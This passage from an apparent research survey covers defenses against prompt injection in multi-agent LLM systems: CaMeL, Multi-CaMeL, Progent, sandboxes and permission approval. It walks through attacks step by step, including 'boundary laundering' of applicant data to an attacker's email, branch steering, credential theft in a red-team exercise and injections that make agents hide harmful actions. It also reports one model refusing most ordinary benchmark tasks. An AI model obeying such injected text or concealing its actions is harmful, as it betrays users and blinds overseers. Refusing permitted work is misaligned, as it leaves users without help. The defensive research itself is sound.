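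This works best for what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks. Let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is *d*. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works for every possible *d*:

⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅

Forwarding a file unread to a named colleague is such a task, but doing whatever is due today on a to-do list is not, because the agent has to read the list to know what to do. If a stranger can add items to the list, the agent can't determine from any label which items the user would want done.

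*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler approach, in which a module between the agent and its tools blocks any call that no rule allows. A rule covers a tool's name and its arguments, so it might allow Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Conventional software then checks whether a change would permit anything new. If not, the change takes effect automatically. If so, someone has to approve it, unless a setting chosen in advance determines the outcome.

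Progent's rules apply only to the call itself, while FIDES and CaMeL also track where the data came from. A rule that lets an agent send Alice any text would also let it send her salary records she isn't supposed to see. A system with labels could block that message because the records' label lists who may read them. But Progent is easier to add to an existing agent because the agent's internal design doesn't have to change.

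### What these defenses cost

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, Slack, banking and travel, and 35 attacker goals. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. In their evaluation, it was much more secure than defenses such as marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with CaMeL and GPT-4o needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as with an undefended agent.

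Progent and FIDES also did well in their first tests. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and completed more tasks than a basic agent, 8% more on GPT-4o and 16% more on OpenAI's o1. But when Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, practical attacks got past every design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding data in variables is not enough without good policies.

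Later retests of CaMeL found the same security but much greater drawbacks. The retests come from papers that propose competing defenses, so the researchers had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared three systems on the full benchmark, with 629 attack cases. The figures for Progent are calculated from the differences that the paper reports.

| System | Successful attacks (of 629) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
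|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 (31%) | 29 (30%) |
| Progent | At least 20 | 337 (54%) | 59 (61%) |
| SecureClaw | 20 fewer than Progent | 356 (57%) | 59 (61%) |

*Kairos* (2026) likewise found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. In tests on small models, *CapLite* (2026) counted 20 successful attacks in 13,935 attempts against CaMeL and 676 against Progent. CaMeL used about 3.3 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and Progent about 2.3 times as many.

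A defense can have a low attack success rate simply because the agent fails to finish its tasks. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs on the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that much of CaMeL's protection came from runs that also failed to complete the user's task. The model often wrote a valid program that stopped too early.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers set CaMeL up. CaMeL's planner writes its program before seeing any tool output, so it needs a description of the output's format. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that the original CaMeL evaluation added it and that they had to do the same. A retest without these format descriptions would understate CaMeL's usefulness.

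The loss in completed tasks also seems to shrink as models improve, though a company would still notice it. Peters-Gill and colleagues put CaMeL on every agent in a system with an orchestrator and four workers, and tested the system on 112 professional tasks. The share of tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

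Desktop tasks are harder to plan in advance because the correct place to click depends on what is on the screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extended CaMeL to these tasks. On 17 tasks, the defended agent produced about 35 times as much output as an undefended one, mostly because the planner had to write long programs covering every screen the agent might encounter. Running the models cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, so checking each step can be expensive too.

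According to McKerchar, writing in 2026, no mainstream software for running agents had adopted either CaMeL or the dual-LLM pattern.

These results show that permissions and isolation can sharply reduce successful attacks. But none of the tests changed how agents were connected while keeping the attack the same, so we can't conclude from them that permissions matter more than topology.

### Sandboxes, and a team of 1,000 agents

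Companies more often isolate agents with a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system or a virtual machine enforces around the agent's code. It applies whatever the model decides to do. Anthropic uses three versions:

- The chat service claude.ai runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, which can't reach the user's own files.
- Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read the user's files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks network access by default.
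- Claude Cowork, a desktop assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that contains only the folders the user has chosen. Passwords stay outside it.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt that looked like routine work. In 25 repetitions, Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address 24 times. The instruction came from the user, so a model trained to follow users had no obvious reason to refuse. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and network traffic would have stopped the theft.

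A sandbox can't stop an attack that its rules allow. An outside researcher found that Cowork's network rules allowed traffic to Anthropic's service, which the product needs to work. A malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload the other files to the attacker's account on that service. The designers saw the rules as a list of safe destinations, but the rules also permitted everything an agent could do at each one. Anthropic fixed the flaw by accepting only requests that carry the session's own credentials.

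*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes isolation on a much larger scale. One lead agent and 999 helpers spent 28.7 hours writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each agent worked in its own sandbox on a separate lightweight virtual machine, with no internet access and with automated monitoring of its actions. Each sandbox could connect only to a gateway, which passed requests to the Claude model, a shared Git repository, and a shared database. The team also needed separate machines for capacity, because a single machine had run short of memory, disk space or processing power at about 100 agents.

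The run is a good answer, at least for some tasks, to the objection that isolated agents can't do ambitious work. A proof suits isolated agents unusually well because they need little outside information and software can check the result. An agent that books travel or answers customers couldn't work under the same restrictions.

Although the agents ran in sandboxes, they could still pass text to each other through the database and the repository. The assigned roles formed a star, with 999 links between the lead and the helpers. But the agents also used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. If every agent could read every other agent's entries, text could pass between any two agents, a total of 499,500 pairs. The database held instructions as well as notes, so a helper might have mistaken a compromised agent's entry for an order from the lead. A grader checked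 the proofs that agents submitted to the repository, but the repository also held written plans, which a proof checker can't verify.

A hostile entry could therefore have spread widely without escaping any sandbox. There was little to steal and no internet connection to send it over, so the likely damage was wasted computation or a spoiled proof. In this design, the shared database affects how many agents an attack can reach, and the permissions limit what it can do.

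### Who writes the rules and approves the exceptions

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to specify its policies and keep them up to date. Willison doubts that ordinary users can do this, because he finds the access rules of Amazon's cloud service difficult even after two decades in application security. A badly written rule can be too loose to stop an attack or so strict that it blocks the user's own task. Writing and maintaining the policies takes more work as the number of agents grows, because each agent needs its own permissions and its own list of agents whose requests it may accept.

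Progent uses a language model to write the rules, which creates a different weakness. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hand-written rules remain prone to error, and that automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. Progent partly addresses this by requiring approval for new permissions, so a fooled model can't widen the rules by itself. But whoever approves the change must then judge whether it is safe. In Progent's example, a legitimate to-do email requires new permissions, and a hostile email asks for one too. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of updates on AgentDojo needed approval, and a person could probably review that many.

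People become careless when a system asks for their approval too often. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic later found that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic also found that people paid less attention as the number of requests grew. It expects approval to work even less well with several agents, whose actions are harder for one person to follow.

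Isolation can reduce the number of permission requests. Claude Code's sandbox cut them by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. Anthropic also built an "auto mode", in which a model approves the safer commands. It blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and fails to block about 17% of those that go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic made auto mode the default for Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026, as Willison noted.

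McKerchar recommends reserving human approval for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as changing a firewall or giving an agent a new tool. Approving a new tool requires particular care in a team, because every agent that can send requests to the agent receiving the tool may be able to use it indirectly.

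## Whether protections on single agents survive when the agents are connected

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL for a single agent that answers to one user. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested a team in which the orchestrator and every worker had CaMeL, and found that this didn't protect the team as a whole. A hostile instruction can pass through two protected agents without affecting either of them, and then take over a third.

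### Control-flow integrity for one agent and for a team

A single agent has control-flow integrity if it always stays within a plan derived from its user's instruction and other trusted information, such as its tool descriptions. Peters-Gill and colleagues extend the definition to a team of agents, requiring that all their tool calls, taken together, always stay within such a plan.

The two definitions differ in who counts as the user. In the definition for the team, the only user is the person who talks to the top agent. But each worker treats the orchestrator as its user, so a worker protected by CaMeL bases its plan on whatever the orchestrator writes. If the orchestrator's message contains an attacker's words, the worker can follow them and still satisfy the definition for a single agent.

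The paper covers teams arranged as a tree, in which every agent except the top one has exactly one parent. All the tests cover only control flow and leave out CaMeL's policies about where data may go. Full CaMeL security includes control-flow integrity, so if that fails in a team, full security fails too.

### How an instruction gets past two protected agents

In the paper's main example, a user asks the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing a company's job applicants. One worker can query the applicant database, and another can send Slack messages and emails. An attacker has placed an instruction in the database to send the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents run CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the privileged and the quarantined model.

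1. The orchestrator's planner reads the user's request and writes a program that gets the data from the database worker, has the quarantined model summarize it, and tells the notification worker to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database worker's planner reads the orchestrator's question and writes a program with a single query. The result includes the hostile line, but the planner never sees it.
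3. The orchestrator's program stores the reply in a variable and has the quarantined model summarize it. The hostile instruction survives the summary.
4. The program inserts the summary into the sentence it sends to the notification worker. That worker's planner reads the whole sentence as a request from its user and adds a step that emails the data to the attacker.

| Agent | What its planner reads | Plan without the injection | Plan with the injection |
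|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request | Fetch the data, summarize it, pass it on | The same |
| Database worker | The orchestrator's question | Query the database | The same |
| Notification worker | The orchestrator's sentence, with the summary inside it | Send the summary to Julie on Slack | Send it to Julie and also email it to the attacker |

In this example of boundary laundering, the attacker took over the agent furthest from the hostile text, and someone who checked the other two agents' programs would find nothing wrong.

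CaMeL's data policies might not have stopped the theft. Suppose the notification worker had a policy that allowed email only to addresses supplied by its user. The attacker's address arrived in a message from the orchestrator, so the policy would have treated it as user-supplied and allowed the email. A fixed list of permitted recipients would still have blocked the email, because it doesn't depend on an address's apparent source.

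Running CaMeL on each agent stops attacks that have to change the plan of the agent that first reads the hostile text. OMNI-LEAK works only if the SQL agent adds a query of the private table, but under CaMeL the agent writes its program before it reads the public table, which holds the hostile text. Consistent with this, the attack failed in all five of Peters-Gill and colleagues' trials, and the agents still answered all the ordinary questions correctly. Five failures are also consistent with a true success rate as high as 45%, so CaMeL's design is better evidence that it stops the attack than the trials are.

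Unlike OMNI-LEAK, the attack on the applicant data succeeded, because the user's own request had already fetched the private data. Running CaMeL on each agent therefore seems to protect data better when the task doesn't require the agents to handle it.

### When protection of each agent is not enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result. In any tree of two or more agents, if at least one tool returns untrusted results, the team lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent in it has that property. The proof depends on what they call an expressivity assumption, which has two parts:

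- For any agent and any of its tools, some instruction makes the agent use that tool and return the result.
- For any two of an agent's tools, some instruction makes the agent use the first and then use the second with an input that depends on the first one's result. The two may be the same tool, and either may be another agent.

Let *A* be the agent whose tool returns untrusted results. Since the team has at least two agents, *A* has a child or a parent.

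If *A* has a child *B*, the second part of the assumption means that some instruction makes *A* use its tool and then give *B* a task that depends on the result. *B* bases its plan on that task, so the plan depends on untrusted data.

If *A* has a parent *P*, the first part gives an instruction that makes *A* use its tool and return the result to *P*. The second part, applied to *P* with *A* serving as both of its tools, gives a request that makes *P* call *A*, read the reply, and call *A* again with a task that depends on that reply. *A*'s second plan then depends on the untrusted data that its own tool returned. The problem can therefore arise with an orchestrator and just one worker.

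Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the assumption as mild. This is true for a general-purpose team, because much of an orchestrator's job is to use one worker's findings in another's task. A designer can make the assumption false by limiting the orchestrator to a fixed menu of tasks, or by requiring it to assign every task before any worker replies, but either restriction would make the team much less useful.

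"Depends on" must also mean that untrusted text can end up in the task. If a worker's reply only determines which of two prewritten tasks the orchestrator sends, that is branch steering, which the paper's definition allows.

The theorem proves only that some request would expose the team. It doesn't show that users often make such requests, or that a model will obey the hostile text when it arrives.

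### Separate channels for instructions and data

Multi-CaMeL, the defense Peters-Gill and colleagues propose, changes how a parent calls a child. The parent sends a message, which the child's planner reads, and a separate set of named values, which the planner can't read. The child's program fetches those values with a special tool while it runs. In the applicant example, the message would tell the notification worker to send the supplied summary to Julie on Slack, and the parent would pass the summary itself as a value.

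The parent's planner is told to keep tool results out of the message, but the protection doesn't rely on its obedience. The interpreter enforces two rules:

- A message to another agent must not depend on any tool's output.
- Values keep their provenance and capabilities when they pass between agents.

The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The user's request determines the top agent's program, which determines every message the agent might send to a worker, so each worker's program also comes only from trusted information. If we replace each call to a worker with that worker's program and continue down the tree, we get one large plan that no tool result influenced. The theorem does not apply to Multi-CaMeL because its second assumption is false there, since no request can make an agent put a tool's output into another agent's task.

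The second rule lets data policies work across the whole team. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) shows why the rule matters even within one agent. In its tests, an intermediate tool summarized or reformatted text from the web. A monitor that looked only at the latest version missed the attack, but one that kept a cumulative list of sources blocked it.

### Choosing among planned branches

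Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering. In one run, the orchestrator asked a worker which of a cooling machine's sensors could reveal an overheating compressor. The orchestrator's program included a second version of the question in case the worker reported an error. An attacker who made the first reply look like an error could trigger the second version but couldn't change its wording.

That choice is harmless, but others may not be. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe an extreme case in *The LLMbda Calculus*, from their tests of single-agent CaMeL without data policies. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the planner wrote a loop that could call any of the tools, depending on what the file said. In two runs, an attacker who controlled the file got the agent to do something the user didn't want. Every call was in the plan, so the agent kept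 its control-flow integrity, but this gave the user very little protection. Multi-CaMeL's two rules wouldn't prevent a worker from writing the same kind of program.

Branch steering, a term from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, is a particular problem for agents that operate a screen, because their plans need many branches. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for these attacks. They succeeded in 89.5% of cases against a plain dual-LLM agent, only slightly less than the 94.4% against an agent with no separation.

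Zingrillo and colleagues' own defense, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent sees any web content, such as which sites the branch may contact or which values it may submit. Separate software then checks each outgoing request against these limits. COBRA reduced successful attacks to zero and kept 97% of the dual-LLM agent's performance on ordinary tasks. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks the limits in force at that moment. The result therefore shows that COBRA enforces its limits, not that the limits rule out every harmful choice. The tests covered only single agents, but similar limits could presumably apply to the calls an orchestrator makes to its workers.

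### Results on MultiAgentDojo

To measure these defenses, Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo from the single-agent benchmark AgentDojo. They divided the tools in each of its four settings among two to four workers and added an orchestrator with no tools except the workers. In the office setting, for example, separate workers handle email, the calendar and files. The division didn't make ordinary tasks harder. Undefended systems completed about 68% of them in both versions, averaged over five models. (The paper gives averages of 71.0% and 71.7%, which don't match its own figures for each model.)

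Pairing each ordinary task with each attacker goal in the same setting gives 40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949 cases for each model and defense. The table shows attack success rates with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% (0.9 to 2.5) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) |
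| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% (33.1 to 39.3) | 0.5% (0.2 to 1.2) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% (21.9 to 27.4) | 0.4% (0.2 to 1.1) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% (1.4 to 3.2) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) | 0.0% (0.0 to 0.4) |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL on each agent accounted for nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. About nine attacks in 4,745 cases (0.2%) still succeeded, all on two older models. The difference between nine and none is unlikely to be chance, and all nine involved boundary laundering, the failure that multi-CaMeL is designed to prevent.

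These results don't show that boundary laundering is rare in general, because the attacks were written for AgentDojo and nobody adapted them to get through CaMeL or to travel from one agent to another. Many may also have been easy to stop. Garby and colleagues examined the banking part of AgentDojo and judged that 97 of its 144 pairs of task and attack require tool calls or file reads that would never be in a plan for the user's task. An attacker who knew a team used CaMeL would target text that the orchestrator was likely to forward, such as a complaint or a meeting note.

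GPT-5.5's perfect record without any defense calls for the same caution. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it may reflect the benchmark's attacks, since adaptive attackers in a large public competition found some successful attacks against every frontier model tested.

### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how the defenses affected task completion on ordinary MultiAgentDojo tasks and on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. They excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the necessary data didn't exist. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with no CaMeL, with CaMeL on each agent, and with multi-CaMeL.

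| Model | AssetOpsBench: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo: none | Each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4 | 67.0 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 53.6 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 | 86.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 48.2 | 78.4 | 38.1 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9 | 55.4 | 50.9 | 76.3 | 42.3 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 27.8 | 13.4 | 7.2 |
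| Average | 79.5 | 57.9 | 54.7 | 67.6 | 44.1 | 35.5 |

CaMeL on each agent lowered performance on AssetOpsBench by 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by an average of 3.2 more. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL on each agent lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85. A company that had already accepted the loss from single-agent CaMeL would therefore lose little more by protecting the whole team, at least with those models.

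The average is small, but results varied a lot between models. GPT-4.1 lost 16 more points with multi-CaMeL, while two models did slightly better, probably by chance. On MultiAgentDojo, the additional loss averaged 8.7 points and was 7.2 even for GPT-5.5. The paper calls the additional loss "modest", which fits the first benchmark better than the second.

Claude Fable 5's MultiAgentDojo results are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks even without an attack. The researchers suspect it recognized features of a security benchmark. On the other 45 tasks, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

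Most failures happened because a planner's program lacked a step that turned out to be necessary only after a result came back.

Sometimes a worker couldn't find the exact machine or date range the orchestrator had asked about, so it returned data for a similar one. The orchestrator's program didn't check for this, so it used the wrong data. No attacker was involved, but a worker that had read false information could mislead the orchestrator in the same way. Kaer had a similar weakness, since its planner also avoided reading what the workers wrote.

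### What the interpreter can miss

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee holds only if its interpreter detects every message that depends on a tool's output. Garby and colleagues found several ways in which the original CaMeL interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends, can miss such dependencies.

One flaw involves steps that a program doesn't take. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is below some threshold. If the program makes the change, the interpreter marks the variable as dependent on the balance. If it doesn't, the variable stays unmarked, even though "yes" reveals that the balance is at or above the threshold. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. But the unmarked variable carries only a yes-or-no answer, and the trusted planner has to write the program this way, so the flaw probably gives an outsider little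 opportunity to insert a new instruction.

Another flaw could be more serious. Garby and colleagues mention in a footnote that CaMeL's interpreter treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program has inserted it into text. The same operation caused boundary laundering in the applicant example, where the program inserted a summary into a sentence. Peters-Gill and colleagues respond to two of the criticisms but not to this one. If their interpreter still has the flaw, its check on messages could miss the case it was built to catch, and only the planner's instructions would keep untrusted text out of the message.

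The remaining problem is that CaMeL retries after a failure. If a policy blocks a program because of a secret value, the failure reveals something about that value, and repeated attempts could reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL, as tested, doesn't retry.

Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value and every conversation with a model carries a label. They proved a stronger property than control-flow integrity and checked the proof with software. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the agent's trusted actions must have compatible probabilities in both.

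To define "compatible", let *μ*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) be the probabilities of outcome *x* in the two runs. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish. The two are compatible if there is some *ω* such that

*μ*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) and *ν*(*x*) ≤ *ω*(*x*) for every *x*, with ∑ *ω*(*x*) ≤ 1

Suppose that, with a clean input, an agent pays the landlord 90% of the time and otherwise stops without acting. A hostile input can lower that to 50% if the agent stops in the other half of the runs. But the agent can't pay the attacker in those runs, because *ω* would have to total at least 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4. An attacker can therefore make the agent stop more often but has little power to make it do something different. Multi-CaMeL doesn't have this property, because branch steering can change what the team does.

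Most practical agents need exceptions to a rule this strict. LLMbda lets the planner mark an untrusted value as trusted, but only before it sees any outside data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also recommends controlled exceptions of this kind. With such exceptions, LLMbda's agent completed 36 of 48 runs of ordinary banking tasks on GPT-5.2, while CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on and 32 with them off.

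Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't prevent this without also blocking the user's request.

The theorem applies to every program in the language, so it should also cover a team of agents that runs entirely inside one LLMbda program. It wouldn't cover agents that different companies run on their own software.

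### Other attempts to protect a whole team

Several other groups reached the same diagnosis. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, argue that existing defenses cover only parts of the path from a user's request to an action, and that combining them doesn't give full protection. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a general failure in which a security-relevant fact is lost or altered between two controls, and lists 32 classes of fault. Boundary laundering fits this description, because the orchestrator passes on the summary without the information that it came from an untrusted database.

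These groups disagree about how much the solution should rely on language models. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches risk labels to a request and carries them through every delegation. It holds irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until software has checked the whole chain that led to them. SafeFlow reduced the average attack success rate on four benchmarks from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at around 90%.

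That is a smaller loss than multi-CaMeL's, but SafeFlow still let through about one attack in eight. The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because SafeFlow's tests include malicious users as well as injections. Multi-CaMeL's interpreter labels data by its source, regardless of its content. In SafeFlow, a language model helps assign the labels, so a hostile text that tricks the model can get past the rules.

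Labels are also useless if a compromised agent can remove them. In *Agentic AI Defense*, Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026) address this with a software layer outside the agents' control that handles all tool calls, signs each label and keeps its own history of what each agent has read. In their tests, this blocked every attack, while a simpler form of label tracking failed once a compromised agent relayed the message. The defense works only if every tool call goes through that layer, so a private channel between two agents would be a gap.

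Other designs try to make isolation less limiting for workers. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a worker can read untrusted data and keep its tools, but the data's labels restrict which calls it can make. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent create a temporary copy of itself to read something untrusted. The copy can return only an answer in a fixed format, and the original continues as it was before the copy read anything. An orchestrator could use either approach to get information from a risky source without permanently taking away a worker's tools.

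### Why peers have no such guarantee

Multi-CaMeL's proof depends on the agents forming a tree, because it starts from one user's instruction to one top agent and follows the plan downward. Peters-Gill and colleagues think the method could extend to systems where several agents share a worker, if the worker starts fresh for each caller. If it kept its history, text from one caller's untrusted sources could influence its plan for another caller.

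Peer-to-peer systems are harder to protect because there may be no top agent whose user is the source of all trusted instructions, messages can travel in circles, and agents may communicate through shared files or queues with no clear moment when one calls another. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave these systems as an open problem. None of the other systems described here has a proof that covers peers that don't share a trusted interpreter or message layer.

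For example, suppose two companies' agents are arranging a delivery as peers. The first agent can base its opening message on its user's request alone. Its next message has to respond to what the other agent wrote, so multi-CaMeL's rule keeps that message out of the instruction channel. After the opening message, almost everything the agents write to each other would be data that their planners can't read, and their original programs would have to anticipate every turn of the conversation.

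A designer could instead let each agent take instructions only from its own user and treat every message from a peer as data. This would prevent boundary laundering, but the agents could no longer freely delegate work to each other, which is a major reason for connecting them.

Some narrower protections don't require the agents to be arranged in a tree. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that issue cryptographic credentials for delegated tasks. An agent can pass on a narrower version of its credential but can't widen it, so a chain of peers can't gain permissions as it gets longer. This limits the damage, but an attacker can still misuse whatever permissions the credential grants.

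With peer links, sensitivity labels may even affect fewer tool calls. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated teams in which an agent that handles sensitive data stays marked as sensitive. In a star, the orchestrator relays messages between workers, picks up their labels and spreads them to other workers. In one comparison with five workers, the star's share of tool calls affected by a sensitive label was about five percentage points above the best achievable level, and the ring's was about three points above it. A full mesh matched the best level, because agents sent data only to those that needed it.

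However, the mesh has more links to monitor. With 20 tool-using agents, a full mesh has 190 links and a star has 20. Gregory and colleagues found that giving the sensitive tools to a few agents reduced the spread of labels in every topology. A designer can restrict the tools this way without adding links.

The simulation used no language models and no attacks, so it measures how much a strict labeling policy would interfere with work, not how safe each topology is. The star's disadvantage should be smaller in a system like multi-CaMeL, which labels individual values, because an orchestrator's planner need not take on the label of a value it never reads.

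## Whether more resistant models make topology matter less

Topology affects what happens after an agent follows a hostile instruction. If agents almost never followed one, designers could choose whatever pattern of links suited the work. Some results with stronger models support this argument. OMNI-LEAK's email attack never worked on Claude Sonnet 4. In Hagag and colleagues' tests, the gaps between topologies mostly shrank with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in MultiAgentDojo without added defenses.

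### Training models to rank instructions

When developers train models to weigh instructions by source, they usually rank the system instructions first and the user's request second, and give text from tools no authority. They train the model on examples where these sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary of a web page that contains an order to send an email. The training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalizes it for sending the email. Anthropic also trains Claude to recognize patterns typical of injections.

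Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can still outweigh its label, but models have become much more resistant to injection. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attack on an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.43% against the later Mythos Preview, about a 40-fold reduction. In browser tests without safeguards, the rate fell from 80.41% to 0.68%. Topology made a much smaller difference in Liang and colleagues' tests, where average success rates ranged from 51% in the mesh to 64% in the star.

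Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports even lower rates. On a benchmark of 1,804 known attacks, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most were between 24% and 53%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a November upgrade to the model, and the new version's rates may differ.

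OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The failure rate was almost 300 times higher for indirect injections, which matter most to a team of agents. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures aren't directly comparable because developers test differently. Anthropic's card gives no separate results for agents that use subagents, so it doesn't show whether hostile text works better after another agent has summarized it.

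### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, OpenAI's GPT-5 family and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

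The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 in which the agent used tools such as email or shopping services, 15 in which it wrote code, and 8 in which it operated a computer through its screen. In each, the agent was partway through an ordinary task, and the participant controlled part of something the agent would read, such as an email or a file. The participant had to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide what it had done.

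Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios of the main rounds, participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants didn't seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

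These rates leave out most cases where the agent took the harmful action but its answer revealed it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and the most resistant models did so in 1% to 3%. The omitted cases matter too, because admitting a leak doesn't undo it. Concealment is a particular problem in a team, because an orchestrator that sees only a worker's final reply then gets no sign of the harmful action.

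In other ways, the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Participants could read the agent's conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models ran without extended reasoning, though reasoning seemed to help the one model tested both ways. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable those models were to single-turn attacks. The models also date from 2025.

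The results give little reason to expect that the problem will be solved as models become more capable in general. Models with higher scores on a test of difficult science questions were only slightly more resistant, and the relationship could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Resistance seems to depend more on how a developer trains its models.

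### Attackers who adapt

A fixed benchmark reuses attacks that people wrote earlier, often for other models, whereas a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attacks got past defenses with a previously reported attack success rate of zero.

The benchmark on which Fable 5.1 did so well has this limitation. Gray Swan built it from attacks in its public competitions, choosing those that worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets in those competitions, because participants tend to tailor attacks to the model they are attacking. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means that nobody wrote the attacks for Fable 5.1, so its 0.1% rate measures how well attacks written for other models carry over to it.

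Anthropic also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from experience. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan then built a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning. The "probes" are an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

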